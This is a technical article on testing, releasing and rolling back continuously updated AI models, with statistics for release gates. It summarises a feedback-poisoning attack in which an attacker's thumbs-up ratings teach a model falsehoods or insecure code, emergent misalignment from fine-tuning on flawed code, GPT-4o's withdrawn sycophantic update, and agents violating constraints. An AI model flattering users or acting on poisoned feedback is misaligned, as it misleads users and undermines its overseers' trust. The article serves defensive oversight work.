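*LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated an attack on a model's weights through user feedback. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a false statement and a harmless one, then gives a thumbs-up whenever the false one appears. After training on this feedback, the model was more likely to repeat the falsehood to other people who asked ordinary questions. One user with access to the rating buttons could carry out the attack, which could also teach the model to write code with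 security flaws.

Large batches give only limited protection against an attacker who submits many ratings. An account that sends 200 ratings a day has a negligible effect among a million, but if those ratings all concern an obscure software library that draws 50 genuine ratings a day, the attacker supplies 80% of the ratings on that subject. An operator should therefore limit each account's weight within a topic as well as overall, and hold back ratings on topics where a few accounts supply most of them.

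### Whether live updates weaken safety training

There is little direct evidence on how these updates affect safety. Jackson and colleagues mention tests for regressions but give no safety results. Xia and colleagues measured recommendations, and Dong and colleagues measured game scores and instruction following. None of them reports whether the updated model still refused dangerous requests.

The CLaaS result is the most encouraging, because the model got better at keeping its operator's rules under pressure. However, the reward measured exactly that. The result shows that live updates can strengthen a safety behaviour when an automatic checker rewards it, but not what happens to safety behaviours that nobody is scoring.

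In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o offline on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Users of a coding assistant often keep insecure code because it works, so a reward for code that users keep could reinforce the same kind of example. Flawed examples would make up a much smaller share of live data than in the experiment, where every example was flawed, and nobody has shown that the effect persists at that lower share.

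An operator can check whether updates are weakening a model's refusals by giving every checkpoint the same set of harmful requests and comparing its refusals with those of the original release. Comparing each checkpoint only with the previous one would miss a gradual decline. A loss of 0.1 percentage points per update would be too small to distinguish from noise, but at one update every five hours it would add up to about 14 points in a month.

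## Testing, releasing and withdrawing updates

A release gate is a set of tests that a checkpoint must pass before its weights go into service. For a model that changes several times a day, the gate must stop both single updates that break something and long runs of updates that each do too little damage to notice.

### Writing the test set before the first update

The operator should write the test set before the first online update, because a team that writes it later tends to leave out abilities the model has already lost. The set needs separate slices for old abilities, for rare groups such as returning users or speakers of small languages, and for safety behaviour. The safety slice should include harmful requests the model must refuse, harmless requests that look similar, and tests for anything else the company's rules forbid.

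Every question in these slices needs an answer that stays correct over time. Kuaishou's Day 1 tests, for example, would block good updates because the videos used as correct answers soon leave the service. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on both a fixed set and a fresh one that reflects recent changes. For a model updated from a stream, the fresh examples should come far enough after the latest training data that the model can't score well by repeating recent labels, as in near-future accuracy.

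A slice's accuracy can stay steady while many of its answers change. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, trained a language model with 7 billion weights on 2,000 medical exam questions, then tested it on questions from other fields. Accuracy there rose by 1.1 points, but 9.9% of the answers had changed, and 7.7% had switched between right and wrong. Running the unchanged model with a different batch size altered only 0.7% of answers, so numerical noise explains little of this. *RADE* tracks such changes with the share of requests on which two consecutive versions choose different outcomes:

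$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x}\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is what version t does with request x, such as answering, declining or passing it to a person. A high value gives the engineers a list of requests to inspect, but it doesn't prove that the update is bad. They still have to score the answers, because two versions can both answer a question and contradict each other.

Averages can hide damage to small groups. In another of Usama and Qadir's experiments, an update that changed stored facts altered only 5.3% of the answers outside its intended scope, but about 90% of the answers to questions about closely related facts. Each important slice of the test data therefore needs its own pass mark.

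A fixed test set also becomes less reliable with reuse. If a team trains ten candidates and releases the one with the highest score, part of its lead is luck. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) therefore recommends that developers evaluate each new version independently of the scores they used to select it. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, study statistical corrections for testing many successive versions on one dataset. The standard correction is so strict that it rejects many good updates. Their correction accounts for the similarity between successive versions, so it approves considerably more good updates.

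### Comparing with the last release and an early one

If a gate accepts a loss of 0.1 points between consecutive releases, and a release goes out every five hours, the model can lose 14.4 points over 30 days, or 144 releases. If the gate also compares each checkpoint with a fixed early version and allows a total loss of one point, it stops the decline at the eleventh release, a little over two days in.

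The comparison with the last release is still necessary, because a model that has improved a lot can lose most of that gain yet beat the early version. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated both failures. They borrowed the term "bio-creep" from drug trials, where each new drug may be slightly worse than the one before it. In their simulations, a developer repeatedly proposed new versions of a diagnostic model. A version could pass if it lost no more than five points on either of two measures and improved on at least one. The table shows the final sensitivity, the percentage of true cases that the model detected.

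| The gate compares each proposal with | Proposals get steadily worse | Proposals improve, then swing up and down |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and keeps the first version | 78.8 | 69.7 |
| The last release | 71.5 | 80.1 |
| The first release | 77.9 | 74.9 |
| Every earlier release | 77.8 | 79.9 |

When proposals got steadily worse, the gate that compared them only with the last release approved about nine, and performance fell by seven points. When the quality of proposals rose and fell, the gate that compared them only with the first release approved about 42, including many that lowered performance. Comparing each proposal with every earlier release worked in both cases. An operator can approximate this by keeping a benchmark version, replacing it only when a new version is clearly better, and testing each checkpoint against both the benchmark and the last release.

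An old recommender is a poor benchmark on today's traffic because it has never trained on today's videos, so it is easy to beat. A better benchmark is a model that the team retrains from stored history about once a month.

The gate should score the current and updated models on both old and new data. Lavoura and colleagues turn the four scores into two measures. Stability is 1 minus the drop in score on old data after the update, and plasticity is the gain in score on new data. The gate should use both measures, because a model that never changes has a perfect stability of 1 but a plasticity of 0.

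### How many examples a test needs

If each model answers its own random sample of questions, the number of questions per model needed to detect a fall in accuracy from $p_1$ to $p_2$ is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The two constants correspond to a 5% chance of reporting a difference that isn't there and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a fall from 80% to 79.5%, n is about 101,000.

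The test can be much smaller if both models answer the same questions, because questions that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. If ρ is the share of questions that exactly one model gets right, then

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\rho}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

With ρ = 2%, about 6,300 questions are enough. On yes-or-no questions, the operator needs correct labels only for the about 125 on which the two models disagree.

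Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, bases a release test on how often two versions disagree. If they disagree on 0.3% of requests, accuracy can't have fallen by more than 0.3 points, so an operator who can accept that loss needs no labels. In replayed tests, 56% of harmless updates passed without labels. Where labels were necessary, the method used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for labelling every sampled request. Engineers must choose which disagreements to label before they know the outcome. If they label the ones that users complained about, the estimate is biased.

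Most release gates cannot detect a drop of 0.1 points. When ρ, the share of questions that only one of the two models answers correctly, is 2%, detecting the drop takes about 157,000 shared questions, or about 2.5 million per model with separate samples. Comparing each update with a fixed reference makes the loss easier to detect, because five such drops add up to 0.5 points after 25 hours. Even if ρ has grown to 5% by then, 16,000 questions are enough.

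The same formulas apply to each slice, so a rare group needs as many test questions as the whole population. The calculation is simpler for behaviour that should never occur. If a model refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test, the operator can be 95% confident that it would comply with fewer than 1% of similar ones.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If a gate tests 20 slices in each of 144 releases a month, and an unchanged slice has a 2.5% chance of appearing to have dropped, the gate gives an average of 72 false alarms a month. Requiring a second failure on a fresh sample cuts that to about two.

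Checking a test repeatedly and stopping at the first good result is also unsafe. Usama and Qadir simulated an operator who recalculated an ordinary statistical bound after every five examples. The operator approved 33% of updates whose true rate of unwanted change was exactly at the limit, instead of the intended 5%. Their method and Balachandran's both use bounds that stay valid however often the operator checks.

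### Copied traffic, then a few users, then everyone

A checkpoint that passes the stored tests should next receive copies of real requests while users continue to see the current model's answers. This stage can catch crashes, slow answers, memory shortages and a sudden jump in the share of answers that differ from the current model's. For a click predictor, it also shows whether the average predicted click rate has moved. It can't show how people would react to the checkpoint's answers, and in a conversation the user's next message responds to the current model's reply.

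The checkpoint then goes to a small share of users, chosen by account so that each person sees one version throughout. This shows how people react to the new version, but a small group takes time to give a clear result. Suppose 1% of the video feed's 2,000 examples a second come from the test group. Detecting a fall in the click rate from 10% to 9.9% takes about 1.4 million examples in each group, which the test group needs nearly 20 hours to produce. Clicks from the same person resemble each other, so the test actually needs more examples and more time.

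A team that releases every five hours can't wait that long. It can enlarge the test group, or accept that this stage catches only large and immediate harm. It should also keep a separate group of users on one fixed version for a month or more. Comparing this group with everyone else measures the combined effect of all the releases since that version, including effects such as boredom that take weeks to appear.

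Some problems show up only after release to all users. A fault that affects one request in a million may never occur in the test group. Feedback loops are also weak during testing, because 99% of the training data still come from the old version's choices. After full release, the new version trains mostly on data from its own choices.

Systems that publish every few seconds or minutes can't put each update through these stages. Tencent's Ekko, which Sima and colleagues designed, sends updates straight to all serving clusters and skips the usual saving and validation. Operators of such systems have to monitor the serving model and run the full set of checks on a saved copy, perhaps once a day.

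### When to slow down, freeze or undo

An operator should decide in advance how to respond to a drop, because arguments about whether it is real take longer than a release cycle. The limits below are examples, and the operator should set the actual limits based on the system's normal variation.

| Response | Example of a trigger | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The share of changed answers per release is twice its usual level | The trainer halves its learning rate, and releases become less frequent |
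| Freeze | A slice falls below the fixed reference in two samples, or labels stop arriving | The current weights keep serving while the system goes on logging |
| Undo | Refusals of harmful requests drop, P99 exceeds its limit, or the predicted click rate is 20% off the observed one | The last version that passed the full gate returns to service |

To undo an update, the operator has to restore both the training copy and the serving copy of the model from an earlier snapshot. Otherwise the trainer continues from the bad weights and publishes the fault again. The operator also has to restore the optimiser's running averages, clear any cached results, and remove the data that caused the problem. The model loses everything it learned after the snapshot. The trainer can recover some of this by replaying the remaining logs, but if normal traffic keeps it busy half the time, replaying a day's data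 takes another day.

How often to save a snapshot depends on what it is for. ByteDance's Monolith saves one a day to recover from machine failures. Liu and colleagues expected to need more frequent snapshots, but saw almost no loss of quality with daily ones. To explain this, they give an example in which the model is split across 1,000 machines, each with a 0.01% chance of failing on any day, so one fails about every ten days. If 15 million daily users are spread evenly across the machines, a failure erases one day's learning about 15,000 of them, or 0.1%. It also erases a day's updates to a thousandth of the dense weights, which matters little because those weights change slowly.

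This arithmetic applies to broken machines. Undoing a bad update returns all 15 million users to yesterday's model, which has no trained vector for any video uploaded since. An operator who may need to withdraw updates therefore has reason to save the model more often. *Check-N-Run* (Eisenman, Matam and colleagues) reports that storage bandwidth and capacity often limit how frequently large recommenders can be saved. For a five-terabyte model, 24 hourly copies and 30 daily ones take up 270 terabytes, unless the operator stores only the changed rows between full copies.

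The daily copies matter because people can take days to notice a fault. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends preserving a configuration that the team can return to. For a language model, that includes the system prompt and tools as well as the weights.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A model can pass a full set of tests and still be unfit for release, as OpenAI found with the GPT-4o update that it withdrew for flattering users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the checks in unusual detail.

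| Check | Result | Why it did not stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Stored tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | No release test measured sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Did not block the release | They mostly covered harm by malicious users |
| A/B test with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the model | It counted thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage, which flattery can raise |
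| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results |

Expert testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy in hands-on testing, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between good metrics and the testers' vague concerns, and it later said it had made the wrong choice.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and extended it to everyone on Friday. It watched early use for two days, and by Sunday the problem was clear. That night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours because the company moved traffic gradually to avoid new faults. A team that released an update every five hours would have made about 19 more releases between Thursday and Monday, so the version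 before its latest release would already have contained the fault.

A larger test would not have helped, because none of the release tests measured sycophancy. A slice of about 700 prompts per version, in which the user states a false belief, would have been enough to detect, for example, a rise from 10% to 15% in the share of answers that agreed with the user. Fortune (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who pointed out that the company's written guidelines had an entire section against sycophancy. OpenAI also had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made them part of the release process.

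The A/B test was also a weak check because it counted the same ratings that the training had rewarded. In its first statement on the case, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, so testing changes separately cannot replace testing the combined model.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B results look good, and sometimes invite volunteers to try a version first. A team making five releases a day would struggle to block every release that makes an expert uneasy. Delaying the release until someone has written a few hundred prompts to test the expert's objection would be more workable.

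### Approving the hundredth version

Passing every test today is weak evidence that a model will still pass them after a hundred updates. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) ran the same 40 scenarios on older and newer models from nine product families. The violation rate fell from the older to the newer model in five families and rose in four, in one case by 22.8 percentage points. These were separate major releases, which differ more than two neighbouring checkpoints do, but a hundred small updates can also add up to a large change.

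The US Food and Drug Administration used to require that medical algorithms stay fixed after approval. According to Usama and Qadir, it now lets manufacturers specify changes in advance, and the EU's AI Act has a similar exemption. Both arrangements need evidence that later updates stay within the approved plan.

Statisticians have proposed a single error budget for the whole series of tests. Under a common schedule, the t-th test may wrongly approve an update with probability $6\alpha/(\pi^2 t^2)$, and these probabilities add up to at most α however many updates follow. With α = 5%, the limit is 3% for the first test and 0.0003% for the hundredth. The amount of data required grows only logarithmically as this limit shrinks, so the hundredth test needs about 3.6 times as much as the first. Balachandran proves that such a budget holds for an endless series of releases. But each approval means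 only that the new version is worse than the last one by less than the permitted amount. These losses can add up to a large one over a hundred correct approvals, so the budget doesn't replace comparison with a fixed reference.

Guarantees of this kind also weaken when the data distribution changes. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that they assume a fixed distribution. In one of Feng and colleagues' 2019 simulations, which of two versions performed better kept changing. The gate that compared each proposal with every earlier release averaged 68.7% sensitivity, while a model that never changed averaged 71.2%. Feng and colleagues suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

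Usama and Qadir limit where an update may act. Before training, the developer declares which requests the update should affect and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the declaration, so that nobody can change it later unnoticed. The operator then runs the old and updated models on copied traffic and counts changed answers to requests outside the declared set, which needs no labels. If none of those answers change, 451 such requests are enough to show that the true share of changed answers is below 2%.

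None of their ordinary LoRA updates met a 5% limit. Most updates met it after the trainer added a distillation penalty for departing from the old model's answers on unlabelled prompts in the same format. After four ordinary updates in a row, 19% of one model's answers and 41% of another's had changed outside all the declared areas. With the penalty, 4.3% and 5.8% had changed.

The limits for successive updates add up, so limits of 5% each reach 100% after 20 updates, or about four days at Cursor's pace, and then guarantee nothing. Comparing the fourth version directly with the original gave tighter limits (5.2% and 6.8%) than adding up the four steps (12.0% and 17.6%). The method also fails on open-ended chat, where changing only the batch size altered the substance of 11% to 21% of answers. Online updates add another difficulty because they respond to whatever users do and have no natural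 boundary. Their operator could instead specify what must not change, such as refusals, and count changed decisions there.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes that developers write a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough, and revise it as the system changes. The argument would draw on comparisons between versions, alert thresholds and the team's ability to undo an update. Its value depends on someone revisiting it at the right time. An operator could base that timing on how much the system has changed, for example by requiring a full review whenever 10% of answers on the fixed test set differ from those of the last version people reviewed.

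### Judging another team's system

Of nine AI providers that *Silent Updates* (2026) examined, seven publish numerical safety results and six compare successive versions. An outsider may still not know which version is answering. On Google's Vertex AI, for example, an automatically updated name always points to the latest stable Gemini model. Someone who has to judge a live system can ask the team the following questions:

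1. Which exact version does each published score describe, and which version is in service today?
2. Did the team write the fixed test set before the first online update, and does anyone use it to choose between candidates?
3. How does the current version compare with one from six months ago on each slice? A list of passed comparisons with the previous release doesn't answer this.
4. What is the smallest drop each slice can detect? With 500 separate questions per model and accuracy near 80%, it is about seven points.
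5. Do the live tests count anything that the training reward doesn't?
6. Which of the company's written rules for the model have no test?
7. Which checkpoints did the gate block recently, and who can overrule it? If it has never blocked one, ask the team to run it on a deliberately damaged model.
8. When did the team last practise restoring an old version, how long did it take, and did the practice include the trainer and the system prompt?
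9. How much may the model change in total before people review it again from the beginning?
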